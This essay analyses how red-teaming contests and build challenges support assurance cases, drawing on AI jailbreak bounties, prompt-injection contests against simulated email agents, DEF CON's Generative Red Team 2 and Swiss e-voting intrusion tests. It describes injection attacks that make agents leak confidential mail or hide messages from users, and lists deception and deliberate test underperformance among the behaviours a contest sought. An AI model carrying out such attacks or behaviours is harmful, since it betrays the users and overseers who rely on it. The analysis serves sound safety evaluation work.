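# Finding failures in a supplied system versus building the system: two designs for challenge problems and the assurance evidence they yield

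## Two kinds of challenge and the evidence assurance needs

A challenge problem is a task that an organisation sets publicly for outsiders to work on, under written rules and usually for a prize. Cryptographers, election authorities, software testers and machine-learning researchers have run such contests, and AI companies and government institutes now run them on language models. If a system survives or wins a contest, its owner may want to cite the result as a reason to trust the system. The strength of that reason depends heavily on how the organisers set the problem.

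Organisers can set a challenge problem in two ways. In a find-failures challenge, they supply a finished system and reward participants for showing where it fails. In a build challenge, they publish a task and a test, then use the test to score the systems participants submit. In both cases, a failure is behaviour that breaks a written requirement for the system, so an answer that is merely odd or disappointing doesn't count.

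| | Find-failures challenge | Build challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the system? | The organisers, before the contest opens | The participants, by submitting one each |
| Who fixes the tests? | The participants, within the rules | The organisers, who usually withhold some |
| What do the organisers reward? | A demonstrated failure | A high score |
| What exists at the end? | A list of failures in the supplied system | A set of ranked systems |

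OpenAI's bounty for biological misuse is a small find-failures challenge. OpenAI pays for a universal jailbreak (roughly, one prompt that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions) and has raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. The terms specify which model versions count. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27, 2026, and only GPT-5.6 counted after that date. This matters because a result applies only to the system under test, meaning the exact version, configuration and surrounding software that participants attacked. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a far larger contest, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 language models and produced over 62,000 violations of stated policies.

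Build challenges have a nearly standard design. In *Challenge design roadmap*, Escalante, Guyon and colleagues (2024) advise organisers to express their main question as one objective metric, show participants their scores on a public leaderboard during development, and pick winners on data that nobody has seen. A recent contest for AI systems that plan and carry out industrial maintenance tasks followed much of this pattern. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) report in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* that 149 teams registered and 11 were in the final ranking. The organisers fixed the underlying language model and froze much of the code, leaving participants to change the planning prompt in one track and the execution logic in the other. A challenge can therefore fall between supplying a system and asking teams to build one, as this contest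 did by having each team build only a part.

The platform that hosts a challenge is not a reliable sign of its design. Most competitions on Kaggle, a data-science platform, ask participants to build something, but Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI used the platform in August 2025 for a contest to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. The prize pool was $500,000, and Weedon (2025) noted in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* that the money was for "novel" vulnerabilities that nobody had identified before.

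### One task, posed both ways

A company might give an AI agent, a language model that can act through software tools, access to an employee's mailbox. The agent can read, summarise, answer and forward mail. Some messages are labelled "confidential". The requirement is that the agent never forwards any part of a confidential message to anyone outside the company.

In a find-failures challenge, the company supplies one version of the agent, with a mailbox of invented messages, and invites participants to email it. Most would probably try prompt injection, which means placing text in an AI system's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The company pays for each email that makes the agent leak a confidential message. At the end, the company has the emails that worked and, if it kept a log, the ones that didn't.

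In a build challenge, the company publishes the requirement, some practice mailboxes with requests from imaginary users, and a scoring rule. Participants write agents. The company runs each agent on mailboxes that no participant has seen, counts the requests it handled properly and the confidential messages it disclosed, and ranks the agents.

In the build version, an agent that never sends anything meets the requirement perfectly. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes safety properties, which specify that some bad event will not occur, from liveness properties, which specify that some good event eventually will. "Never forwards a confidential message" is a safety property, and "answers the user's mail" is a liveness property. The scoring rule has to cover both, or an agent that does nothing can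 win. In the find-failures version, the company has already dealt with this, well or badly, by supplying an agent that handles mail.

The example resembles real contests. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) supplied a simulated email assistant, and 839 participants made 461,640 attempts on it over two phases. In the last of four levels, a simulated user asked the assistant about the second-quarter budget. The attacker's email had to reach the assistant among the search results, get past the defences, and make the assistant send out a profit forecast from a different email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) included an email scenario in which the attacker had to make the agent mark a contract-deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user would miss the deadline. No confidential text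 leaves the mailbox in that attack, so it would not count as a failure under the requirement above, even though it harms the user.

Some contests mix the designs. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA and described in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), participants submit programs that search supplied code for vulnerabilities and patch them. In a 2024 competition that Abdelnabi and colleagues count among their predecessors, participants submitted both defences to protect a secret and attacks to extract it.

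### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose the company now wants to switch the agent on. It has a list of failures or a ranking, and it must explain to a board, a customer or a regulator why that result justifies the decision. Engineers in safety-critical industries call this explanation, when written down, an assurance case. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) defines an assurance case as an auditable artefact that makes "a convincing and sound argument for a claim" from tangible evidence and within a stated context. When the top claim concerns safety, people usually call it a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an organised, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for the particular setting in which it will run.

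A claim is a statement that someone can evaluate as true or false. "The agent is trustworthy" is too vague to be one. "Version 3 of the agent, running in the sales department's mailboxes, does not forward confidential messages outside the company" is better. Large claims rarely have direct evidence, so people who write assurance cases break them into smaller ones until, as *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) explains, they reach claims to which they can attach a test result, a monitoring report or a code review. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. This is where people can most easily misuse a contest result, since an accurate log of attacks may not support the claim it is attached to.

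ISO/IEC/IEEE also require an item of evidence to include the artefact itself, its scope of applicability, its uncertainty (including how credible the source is) and its assumptions. A press release about a contest would not meet this requirement. For the email contest, the artefact would be the log of attempts and outcomes. The scope would be attacks by email on this version of the agent, which excludes, for example, a dishonest employee with access to the settings. The uncertainty would include the chance that the judging missed some failures. One assumption would be that the invented mailbox resembles a real one in the respects that matter.

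The two designs tend to yield different kinds of evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its failures for its owner or an evaluator, as empirical evidence about behaviour, and benchmarking as comparative evidence. By that classification, the list of failures from the first design is empirical and the ranking from the second is comparative. The ranking helps the company only if the agent it plans to deploy was among the entries, or is similar enough to one that someone can argue the score carries over.

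A safety case requires the company to write down which claim the contest is supposed to support, but the format itself is not a guarantee. *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective.

### Four claims a reader could want supported

For the email agent there are at least four candidates:

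1. A failure exists. At least one incoming email makes this version of the agent forward a confidential message.
2. Failures are rarer than a stated rate. Fewer than one in 100,000 of the emails the company receives has that effect.
3. Finding a failure costs more than a stated effort. A skilled attacker who knows the defences needs more than, say, forty hours.
4. A system that does the task can be built. Some agent handles the requests and forwards nothing confidential.

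The claim that a failure exists is the easy one to settle, and find-failures challenges do so routinely. One email and a log entry are enough, provided the judging is sound. Dziemian and colleagues had a program check whether the agent took the harmful action, and in most scenarios they also had a language model score whether the agent's final reply kept the attack hidden from the user.

A rate claim needs something that a contest doesn't naturally supply, namely a population of cases over which the rate holds. Corso and colleagues write the probability of failure as

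P_fail = E[ 1{ f(x) ∉ ψ } ]

Here x is a sequence of things that happen to the system, drawn from a probability distribution meant to model its real environment; f(x) is the resulting course of events; and ψ is the requirement. The bracket equals 1 when the course of events violates the requirement and 0 when it doesn't, so the average is the share of cases that end in failure. For the email agent, x could be a day's incoming mail. But contestants write emails to make the agent fail and drop the ones that don't work, rather than drawing them from the company's ordinary mail.

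The attack success rate, which is successful attacks divided by attempts, is a different quantity from P_fail, and it depends on which attempts are counted. Dziemian and colleagues recorded 8,648 successes, which is about 3.2% of all 271,588 attempts but about 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants chose to send for judging after seeing how the agent had responded. Neither figure estimates how often the company's agent would leak in ordinary use. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because their attackers could see the conversation and knew the exact target action, advantages that real attackers often lack. That seems right as far as information goes, but more skilled attackers with the same information might have succeeded more often.

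Security engineers have long wanted to support claims about how much effort an attack takes. The *Conference Report* on COMPASS '96, a meeting on computer assurance, describes an experiment from Chalmers University in Sweden based on the hypothesis that a system is more secure if breaking in takes more effort. The researchers had no real data on effort, so they had students try to breach a system. The times to a breach looked roughly exponential, with an expected value of four hours. Abdelnabi and colleagues counted submissions instead of hours. In their first phase, teams that eventually got past a defence had first made an average of 89 submissions when it was a text classifier and 506 when it was a language model judging each email. The gap is informative about the two defences, but the averages leave out every team that gave up, and the spread around 506 is almost twice that number. The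 same number of submissions also takes a different amount of effort if an attacker can automate them.

Build challenges can test the fourth claim. A single entry that does the task establishes it, within the limits of the test. If every entry fails, that shows only that these participants didn't manage it in the time they had. A ranking alone doesn't show that anyone did the task well, because some entry always comes first. In the industrial contest that Patel and colleagues analysed, the winning team's entry in the execution track scored 72.73% on the public scenarios and 45.45% on the hidden ones. The email task requires that the agent never forward confidential material. An agent that forwarded none in 500 hidden mailboxes might still do so in the next one, and judging that risk requires an estimate of the failure rate or evidence of how hard somebody has tried to make the agent fail.

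### What an unbroken system shows

One valid failure refutes "this never happens". It has to be valid: the attack falls within the rules, the organisers ran it on the system under test, and the outcome breaks the written requirement. Given that, no quantity of earlier good behaviour can rescue the claim. (A claim about rates can survive, since one leak is compatible with fewer than one in 100,000.)

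Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can show a system to be insecure but can never show an arbitrary system to be secure, because protection is meant to last into an unspecified future and no period without incident rules out a later one. He reports using a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but by his argument this doesn't show that the password was secure. A claim about a specified interval, such as "no confidential message left the mailbox during the contest", can be checked, but the company needs a claim that extends beyond the contest.

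Formal proof can rule out failures altogether, but only under assumptions about what an attacker can do, and it mostly can't be applied to large neural networks. The alternative is to search for failures. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues from this that security claims should develop through counterexamples, much as Popper thought scientific theories should. After each failure, the system's owner must repair the system or narrow the claim, and a repaired system must be tested as a new one.

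An unsuccessful search for failures can still provide some evidence of safety. Corso and colleagues allow that a system may count as safe when nobody has found a failure "after adequate exploration", and that confidence grows with further sampling. But readers can't judge whether the exploration was adequate if they are told only that no failure was found. How much confidence a given number of unsuccessful attempts justifies is a statistical question with its own assumptions.

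LLMail-Inject shows how much the search for attacks matters. On earlier benchmarks, which used small sets of attacks written from fixed templates, fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. Someone who had seen only that figure could reasonably have called the model robust, but when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks that people had written for their contest, 32% succeeded.

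In the second phase of the same contest, no submission got past the full stack of defences around GPT-4o-mini, one of the two models. To use that result in an assurance case, the company would have to report that the phase lasted five weeks, that it drew 90,916 submissions across 24 combinations of model, defence and setting, and that a filter blocked close variants of attacks from the first phase. It would also need the number of submissions aimed at that combination, since participants could work on easier ones instead.

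## What organisers fix when they supply the system

Before a find-failures challenge opens, the organisers choose the system version, its environment, what participants can see of the system, which attacks the rules allow, what counts as a failure and who decides whether one has occurred. Each choice narrows the claim that a result can support. Swiss Post, Switzerland's national postal company, is a useful example because it has repeatedly opened its internet voting system to public attack since 2019, and both it and the authorities have published much of what happened.

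### The version and the copy

In 2017 the Swiss federal government and the cantons decided that any e-voting system with "complete verifiability" had to undergo a public intrusion test. Complete verifiability means that voters can confirm that the system recorded the vote they meant to cast (individual verifiability), and auditors can confirm mathematically that nobody altered the votes afterwards (universal verifiability). Swiss Post opened such a system, developed by the Barcelona company Scytl, to public testing from February 25 to March 24, 2019.

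No voter had used this version. Four cantons were running an older one that offered only individual verifiability, so even a perfect test result would have supported no claim about the software people were then voting with. A flaw found in the new version would also be present in the old one if they shared the faulty code, but a failed attack on the new version is no evidence about the parts of the old version that differ from it.

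Participants attacked a copy of the planned production system. According to the test steering committee's final report, *Vote électronique* (Bundeskanzlei, the Swiss Federal Chancellery, 2019), the copy had the same structure as the original, except that Swiss Post had switched off Fail2Ban, a tool that blocks suspicious internet addresses, to avoid hindering participants unnecessarily. This favoured the attackers, so their lack of success is slightly better evidence than it would otherwise have been. If someone had broken in, Swiss Post would have had to check whether Fail2Ban would have stopped them. A test on a copy also involves no real election, so it can't show how voters and officials behave around the system when the result counts.

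### What participants could see and what they could attack

Participants could read the system's source code but had to attack the running system over the internet. The government's requirements, in Staatskanzlei Freiburg's *Anforderungen von Bund und Kantonen zu öffentlichen Intrusionstests* (2019), obliged Swiss Post to publish the documentation and source code before the test and to supply participants with voting cards. Testing with access to a system's source code, weights or internal states is called white-box, and testing without it is black-box. This was therefore a white-box test on paper. But SCRT, the Swiss security company that ran the test for the government, later wrote that the opportunity to attack vote secrecy or corrupt votes on the server side was "very limited since the back-end was not directly accessible to the participants", according to PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered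 16 'minor' vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system*.

This limitation is more serious for a verifiable voting system than for an online shop. Haines, Lewis and colleagues explain in *How not to prove your election outcome* that Swiss law required the verification to expose cheating as long as at least one of the server-side components was honest. To test that, somebody has to act as a dishonest server, which an outsider without access to the servers can't do. An unsuccessful attack from the internet supports a claim about break-ins from the internet, but it is weak evidence for the stronger property that justified offering the system to all voters.

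The scope is the parts of the system and the kinds of attack that the rules allow and reward. In this test, it covered attempts to manipulate votes, read them, break their secrecy or get round the measures protecting them. Much else was excluded, and the Bundeskanzlei's *Öffentlicher Intrusionstest* (2019), a factsheet from the day the test opened, gives the organisers' reasons for the main exclusions.

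| Excluded | The organisers' reason | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Overloading the servers (denial of service) | The attack is well known and would have disrupted the test; voters can still vote by post or in person | Whether voters can reach the site during an attack |
| Attacks on voters' own devices | They are illegal, and the organisers couldn't tell a simulated attack from a real one | Whether a vote stays secret on an infected phone or laptop |
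| Deceiving voters or staff with forged messages | People who know about the test would be on their guard | Whether a forged message can persuade voters to skip the checks |
| The cantons' own computers | They are physically cut off from networks, so a remote test would reveal little | Whether the preparation, decryption and counting of votes are secure |

Most of these reasons are sensible. In Kanton Graubünden's *Q&A Öffentlicher Intrusionstest von Vote électronique*, officials conceded that some forbidden attacks involved a relevant risk, but argued that there were more effective ways to control it than a public test. That may well be true, but anyone writing an assurance case then has to get the evidence about those risks from those other measures.

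The requirements also excluded any manipulation of votes that individual verifiability would detect. Before an election each voter receives a sheet of codes by post, and after voting the voter compares the codes on the screen with those on the sheet. An attack that changed a vote and produced the wrong codes therefore didn't count as a failure, because the voter would notice. The result rests on the assumption that voters compare their codes. The test provided no evidence on whether they do, since the rules also forbade tricking voters into skipping the comparison.

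The rules also had legal force, because Swiss Post's consent protected participants from prosecution only for attacks that the test allowed. In *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019), Swiss Post listed unsuccessful attempts to overload the system among its results, even though the rules barred such attacks. Because anyone who had accepted the rules had a strong reason not to try, this result is weak evidence that the system would stay available under a determined attack.

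### An intact ballot box and three critical flaws

By the end, 3,186 people had registered, and between them they said they were from 137 countries. Of these, 1,090 people or teams logged in to the test platform, 822 people obtained voting cards, and 80 people submitted a total of 173 reports to SCRT. SCRT confirmed 16 reports as breaches of good security practice, such as using an outdated web framework. Swiss Post had offered up to 150,000 francs in total and paid 2,000. Nobody got into the infrastructure, manipulated a vote or broke the secrecy of the ballot.

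Swiss Post announced that around 3,200 international IT experts had carried out targeted attacks on its system, but the Bundeskanzlei's final report doesn't support that description. About three-quarters of those who registered never obtained a voting card, and the steering committee assumed that the participants included interested citizens as well as experts.

Meanwhile, the researchers Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague were reading the source code, which Swiss Post had released on February 7. They found three critical flaws and published the first on March 12, while the test was still running. In a later paper with Thomas Haines, they explained how the flaws work.

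One flaw concerned the shuffling of votes. To keep votes secret, several servers in turn shuffle the encrypted votes before anyone decrypts them. Each server must supply a mathematical proof that it only changed the order and didn't substitute any votes. Haines and colleagues found that the system provided no evidence of how certain parameters in these proofs were generated. Whoever generated them could know a hidden relation between them, called a trapdoor. A server that knew the trapdoor could replace votes and still produce a proof that passed verification.

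Another concerned the proof that a voter's device sends along with an encrypted vote. In simplified form, the device has to prove that F = E^k, where E is the encrypted vote, k is a secret number, and g and K = g^k are public. The device picks a random number a and computes

B₁ = g^a,  B₂ = E^a,  c = H(K, F, B₁, B₂),  z = a + ck

H is a hash function, which turns its inputs into an unpredictable number, so c serves as a challenge that the device can't choose. The verifier recomputes c and accepts the proof if g^z = B₁K^c and E^z = B₂F^c. This is convincing only if the device has to commit to every other value before it computes c, but the system left E out of the hash. A dishonest device could therefore pick F and B₂ freely, compute c and z, and then set E = (B₂F^c)^(1/z). The second equation then holds whether or not F = E^k.

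With a false proof of this kind, a malicious device could submit a nonsense vote and still receive the codes the voter expected. The voter would think the vote was valid, but the authorities would find it invalid when they decrypted it. Participants in the intrusion test might have been able to mount this attack, because it needed only a manipulated voting client. The organisers had offered a reward for defeating the code check, but nobody reported trying this attack. The attack on the shuffle, by contrast, required control of a server that participants couldn't reach.

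In *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019), the Swiss Federal Chancellery acknowledged that the system didn't meet the legal requirements because of the first flaw. One of the three flaws also affected the older system in the four cantons, and Swiss Post withdrew that system from the vote of May 19. Swiss Post ruled out past manipulation on the grounds that the error would have produced invalid votes, which decrypting the ballot box would always have revealed. In July, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post rolls out more secure version of e-voting platform*, it abandoned the system altogether, which made it unavailable for the October federal elections. The Chancellery announced a review of the certification process, which included an intrusion test by an accredited body and was supposed to catch such problems.

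### Whether the flaws belonged to the test

Official accounts differ on whether the flaws were found as part of the public intrusion test. On March 12 the Chancellery wrote that "testers" had uncovered the first flaw during the test, and it described the release of the source code as part of the test. Swissinfo's *Additional flaw found in Swiss Post e-voting system* likewise reported that the researchers had identified the second flaw as part of the test. At the end of March, however, Swiss Post published separate tables for the intrusion test (173 reports, 16 confirmed, none critical) and the source code (84 reports, 28 accepted, three critical). In August the steering committee placed the flaws outside the test because nobody had demonstrated them by attacking the system under test.

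The terms of access kept the researchers who found the worst flaws from taking part. Swiss Post required anyone who wanted access to the code to agree not to publish a vulnerability until 45 days after the last communication with the owners about it. Lewis told PortSwigger that agreeing to this would have been unethical, since the public had a right to know about critical problems in its voting system. The researchers instead got the code from a copy circulating online. SCRT thought that the overlap between the intrusion test and the source-code programme had probably damaged the test's credibility.

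The committee has a good case on the wording of the rules. The requirements described a test in which people attack a running system, and Swiss Post published the code to help them prepare. But a reader of an assurance case wants to know whether someone could alter votes without detection, and the flaws bear on that question whichever table lists them. "None critical" accurately summarised the intrusion test, but it would have been dangerous to treat it as a summary of the whole system. The committee called the reports about the source code the most valuable, and recommended that the authorities consider rewards for such findings in future.

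### The Swiss tests since 2022

The authorities have since changed the arrangement. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting* (2022) has independent bodies examine the cryptographic protocol, the software, the security of the infrastructure and its operation, and the protection against intrusion on the Chancellery's behalf. Cantons must also involve the public. Under Article 13, each canton designates a body to receive suggestions about flaws in the published documents and from attempts to break into the online system "as part of public tests". The body must evaluate the suggestions and publish its assessment, and the canton must ensure suitable financial rewards. Flaws found by reading the documents or attacking the system now go through the same procedure, so much of the 2019 dispute could not recur in that form.

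Swiss Post treats the public intrusion test as a recurring legal requirement. It has also tried to deal with the unreachable back end. Its *Final report on the e-voting public intrusion test July 2024* (2024) distinguishes the intrusion test, on an exact copy of the production environment, from tests in which experts run the whole system on their own computers and can look for errors in the parts they couldn't reach directly online. Later intrusion tests have not always lasted as long as the first. The 2019 requirements set a minimum of four weeks, the length of a real voting period, but the 2024 test lasted 17 days.

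The latest test ran from July 6 to 24, 2026. In *Hacker test passed*, Dauner (2026) reported for Swiss Post that it had received 85 reports and confirmed six, including one of high severity, one of medium severity and none that were critical. An attacker might have used the high-severity flaw to disrupt the voting server, but not to tamper with votes already cast. Swiss Post paid out about 38,000 francs. Visitors from 5,479 internet addresses accessed the test infrastructure, up from 2,600 the year before, but these figures don't show how many people visited or how many attacked the system. Swiss Post also gave 20 selected testers more ways to examine the system in detail. Dauner doesn't say whether those testers found the more serious flaws, which would indicate how much the extra access helped.

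For comparison, the Chancellery commissioned the SCRT team at Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, to examine two recent versions of the system with a white-box method. The team spent five days on version 1.5.2.2 in December 2025. Orange Cyberdefense's *E-voting 1.5.2.2* found weak access control in the application, including functions that anyone could call without logging in. A firewall in front of the application protected it effectively, so the company rated the overall risk as low, but it advised Swiss Post to fix the application as well.

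In March 2026 the company spent 15 working days on version 1.5.3.2. Orange Cyberdefense's *E-voting 1.5.3.2 Security Audit Report* (2026) describes how the engineers first installed the system on their own machines and ran into a faulty script. While trying to work around it, they noticed that a program used by election operators inserted a network address typed by the operator into a system command without checking it. A malicious operator could therefore run any command on that computer, and could use this to block particular voters' voting cards. The company again rated the risk as low because the attacker would need a highly privileged position. It found no problems in the voting portal and no way to compromise the secrecy or integrity of votes.

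Somebody attacking the voting portal from outside would never have seen the operator's screen. The engineers found the fault because they had the code and were allowed to install everything. The July test produced a finding that Swiss Post graded as high, a more severe rating than the engineers had given in March. This doesn't show that the engineers missed it, because Dauner doesn't give the version tested in July. The ratings also aren't directly comparable, since Orange Cyberdefense bases its "low" on impact and probability. The March examination left out denial-of-service attacks and social engineering, which the 2019 test had also excluded. Adding a commissioned examination to a public test gives deeper coverage of the software but doesn't necessarily cover what the public test left out.

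### When the documentation defines failure

Although the law sets requirements for e-voting systems, participants and owners can still disagree about what the documents require. In the 2025 intrusion test, a participant noticed that sending the same invalid login attempt five times would block a voting card, and argued that this contradicted the specification. Swiss Post replied in its *Results from the 2025 public intrusion test* that the blocking was intended, and that an attacker would first need a credential far too long to guess. It paid the participant €500 and said it would clarify the specification, but left the login behaviour unchanged.

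In August 2024 the organisers of Generative Red Team 2, an event at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, challenged participants to show that a system departed from its description. The system combined OLMo, an openly published language model from the Allen Institute for AI, with WildGuard, a second model that filtered harmful requests and replies. The description was a model card, which stated what the system was for and how well it performed. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The organisers had deliberately made the card's claims lofty and unachievable, so flaws were certain to exist.

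The definition demanded more than many participants expected. According to a prize-winner's account for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, one claim in the card was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single bad answer is consistent with that claim. If the claim were true, 20 such questions, chosen without regard to whether they would draw a bad answer, would produce at most one bad answer on average, and four or more less than 2% of the time. To refute the card, a participant therefore needed a set of prompts and a defensible way of choosing them. Many security researchers submitted a single working attack, because that is how they are used to proving a vulnerability.

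A panel of researchers from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged the reports. They considered whether the flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it violated the documentation. They made quick checks first and gave a report a full review only if it passed. They returned most reports to the participants at the first stage. The system logged every prompt and reply so that participants couldn't mislead the panel by submitting only the failures. Spot checks found reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

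The process could still barely handle the volume of work. McGregor and colleagues compare each report to a small scientific paper in need of peer review. The organisers had planned everything in three months. They used four separate pieces of software, none of which let participants label the model's answers as harmful or harmless. The automatic scoring tools they provided were more confusing than useful. Participants had received little guidance, and the panel ended up acting as a help desk.

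The panel changed the rules during the event. It introduced a $50 bounty for an interesting single prompt and kept $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then began submitting single jailbreaks that they could produce in bulk, and the panel stopped paying for those at the end of the first day. One security engineer was frustrated by both the initial refusals and the later restriction, but eventually earned $2,350, including two $500 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. The prize-winner who wrote for CSET recalls that the organisers also began to require reports in English, because the judges had struggled to grade answers in languages such as Japanese and Korean. These changes were reasonable for an overloaded panel, but they mean that the 200 reports do not reflect a consistent standard, since a submission that earned a bounty on Friday might not have earned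 one on Saturday.

The prize-winner's report shows that whether a behaviour counts as a flaw can depend on which document it is judged against. The participant asked OLMo about laws that didn't exist, and the model confidently summarised them. The first version of the report had eight prompts, and the judges asked for 20. The report won the prize for best single submission, and the organisers amended the model card to warn against relying on the model for professional advice. But as McGregor and colleagues acknowledge, other documentation, which participants hadn't received, already ruled out legal advice. The behaviour was therefore a flaw according to the model card, but the fuller documentation had already disclaimed that use. A developer can remove this kind of failure by narrowing the system's stated purpose, and sometimes that is the right thing to do. The developer then has to narrow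 the claim in the assurance case as well, and somebody has to prevent users from doing what the document no longer covers.

While processing reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it should have triggered a guaranteed refusal. Instead, the system sent the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, which OLMo didn't always follow. This made jailbreaks easier, and the vast majority of reports concerned the filtering of harmful content. The jailbreaks were genuine failures of the system used at the conference, but the developers would have to test separately whether they would have worked with the two models connected as intended.

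### Fixed targets and the people who judge them

Organisers can avoid much of this argument by deciding beforehand exactly what an attacker has to achieve. Gray Swan, a company that hosts public attacks on AI models, did this in the contests that Zou and colleagues and Dziemian and colleagues describe. Each scenario specified a harmful outcome. Automatic judges decided whether an attempt had produced it, and participants could appeal to people if they thought the judge was wrong. Judging attempts this way lets a contest handle hundreds of thousands of them, whereas 200 essays were enough to overwhelm a panel of experts.

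The drawback of fixed targets is that participants find only the failures that the organisers thought of. The prize-winning report at Generative Red Team 2 was about a model inventing a law. Nobody had set that as a target, so a contest with fixed targets would not have counted it. A result from fixed targets supports a claim only about those outcomes, such as "this email doesn't make the agent forward the confidential message", and other kinds of misbehaviour need other tests.

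Automatic judges also make mistakes. For the email agent that must never forward confidential messages, a program that searches outgoing mail for their exact words will miss leaks that are paraphrased or translated. It will also record a leak when the agent sends the same words from a public source. A language model can recognise a paraphrase, but it may misjudge borderline cases, and an attacker who controls text it reads may be able to influence its verdict.

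Appeals correct only some of these errors, because participants have a reason to appeal when a valid attack is rejected but no reason to report an invalid one that was accepted. Unless the organisers also check a sample of the accepted attempts, appeals can raise the number of recorded successes but not lower it. A few false successes are a nuisance for a company that wants to find and repair weaknesses, but they bias an attack success rate by an amount that is unknown until someone checks the accepted attempts.

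The panel of human judges at Generative Red Team 2 found that whether an answer was harmful could depend on why the user wanted it, and that some content was taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. The panel had to consult legal experts and look up whether a chemical formula was dangerous. McGregor and colleagues suggest that an organisation that can't judge reports about a particular use of its model should consider prohibiting that use.

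A competent judge may not be independent of the system's owner. In the Swiss test of 2019, the government chose SCRT to evaluate the reports, with Swiss Post assisting and a committee of federal and cantonal officials supervising. The committee reported that the three never disagreed about a finding. By 2025, Swiss Post and YesWeHack, the company that hosts its bug bounty, were jointly deciding which reports to accept. This is normal in commercial bug bounties, and the owner usually understands the system best, but it gives the owner a say in whether its own system has failed.

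In its August 2025 contest to find novel flaws in its gpt-oss models, OpenAI named the kinds of problem it was interested in, among them reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve), deception, deliberate underperformance in tests, and misuse of tools. Weedon welcomed the contest but asked who decides what counts as evidence, which risks deserve attention, and how the findings affect decisions. She noted that OpenAI didn't emphasise familiar harms such as misinformation or unhealthy attachment to chatbots, and hadn't made clear which vulnerabilities it already knew about or whether it had dealt with them. Without that information, she argued, outsiders can't easily tell whether such an exercise improves safety or is "sophisticated accountability theater".

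The restriction to novel findings makes the problem worse. A known but unrepaired weakness earns nothing under this rule and may never appear in the results, so a short list of prize-winning findings could mean that the model has few flaws or that most of its flaws were already known. The restriction is still a sensible way to spend prize money, since OpenAI gains little by paying for what it already knows.

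OpenAI argued for the contest, in words Weedon quotes, on the grounds that thousands of independent minds could find subtle problems and that "every new issue found can become a reusable test". That is a good reason to hold the contest, but it leaves open her question about who decides. She proposed that OpenAI publish how it weighs different perspectives, which risks it chooses to address and why, and whether findings lead to real changes. The Swiss rules already require something similar. The body that receives a report must publish its assessment and any measures taken, so outsiders who disagree with the verdict can at least see it.

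Releasing a model's weights for download also makes it harder to say which versions the test results apply to. The weights that OpenAI published won't change, so they are an unusually stable test target. But the licence lets anyone modify the model, and OpenAI can't impose safeguards on other people's copies or recall them if a serious flaw emerges. A developer who retrains the model or puts it behind a different filter would have to repeat the winning attacks to learn whether they still work.

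## How prizes and participants decide what is searched

The rules of a challenge to find failures in a supplied system limit where participants may look. Within those limits, they search where they expect money, reputation or an interesting problem. A system can therefore survive a contest because nobody who could break it thought it was worth trying.

In the 1990s, companies selling security products often offered prizes to anyone who could break a product, and treated the absence of a winner as proof that the product was strong. Schneier (1998), in his cryptography and computer security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, argued that the absence of a winner proved nothing because the rules were usually unfair, nobody controlled the analysis, and the prizes were poor incentives.

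### Schneier's three objections

Cryptanalysts, who study how to break ciphers, normally assume that an attacker knows everything except the secret key. They also value partial results, such as an impractical attack that shows a cipher is weaker than advertised. But contest sponsors often handed out an encrypted file, kept the method secret and paid only for the decrypted text. In the mid-1980s the designers of the FEAL cipher supplied an encrypted file in this way, and nobody won. Cryptographers have since broken FEAL repeatedly with statistical attacks, and Schneier reports general agreement that it was badly flawed. Such attacks usually need many examples of text before and after encryption, which the contest didn't supply.

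To show what he meant by uncontrolled analysis, Schneier asked whether ten people who each work 100 hours on a contest produce 1,000 hours of analysis, or whether they all try the same things. Suppose that 100 hours of work gives one competent person a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw. If ten such people work independently, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten try the same things, the probability stays at 10%. If the ten are curious amateurs, the probability may be close to zero.

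His main objection to the incentives was that the prizes were too small for the work. At $125 an hour, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks of a competent cryptanalyst's time, which he thought was not enough even to read through the code. The cryptanalyst might also find nothing, lose to someone faster, or face a sponsor who refuses to pay. Paid consulting is safer, and publishing a paper on a well-known system does more for a cryptanalyst's reputation.

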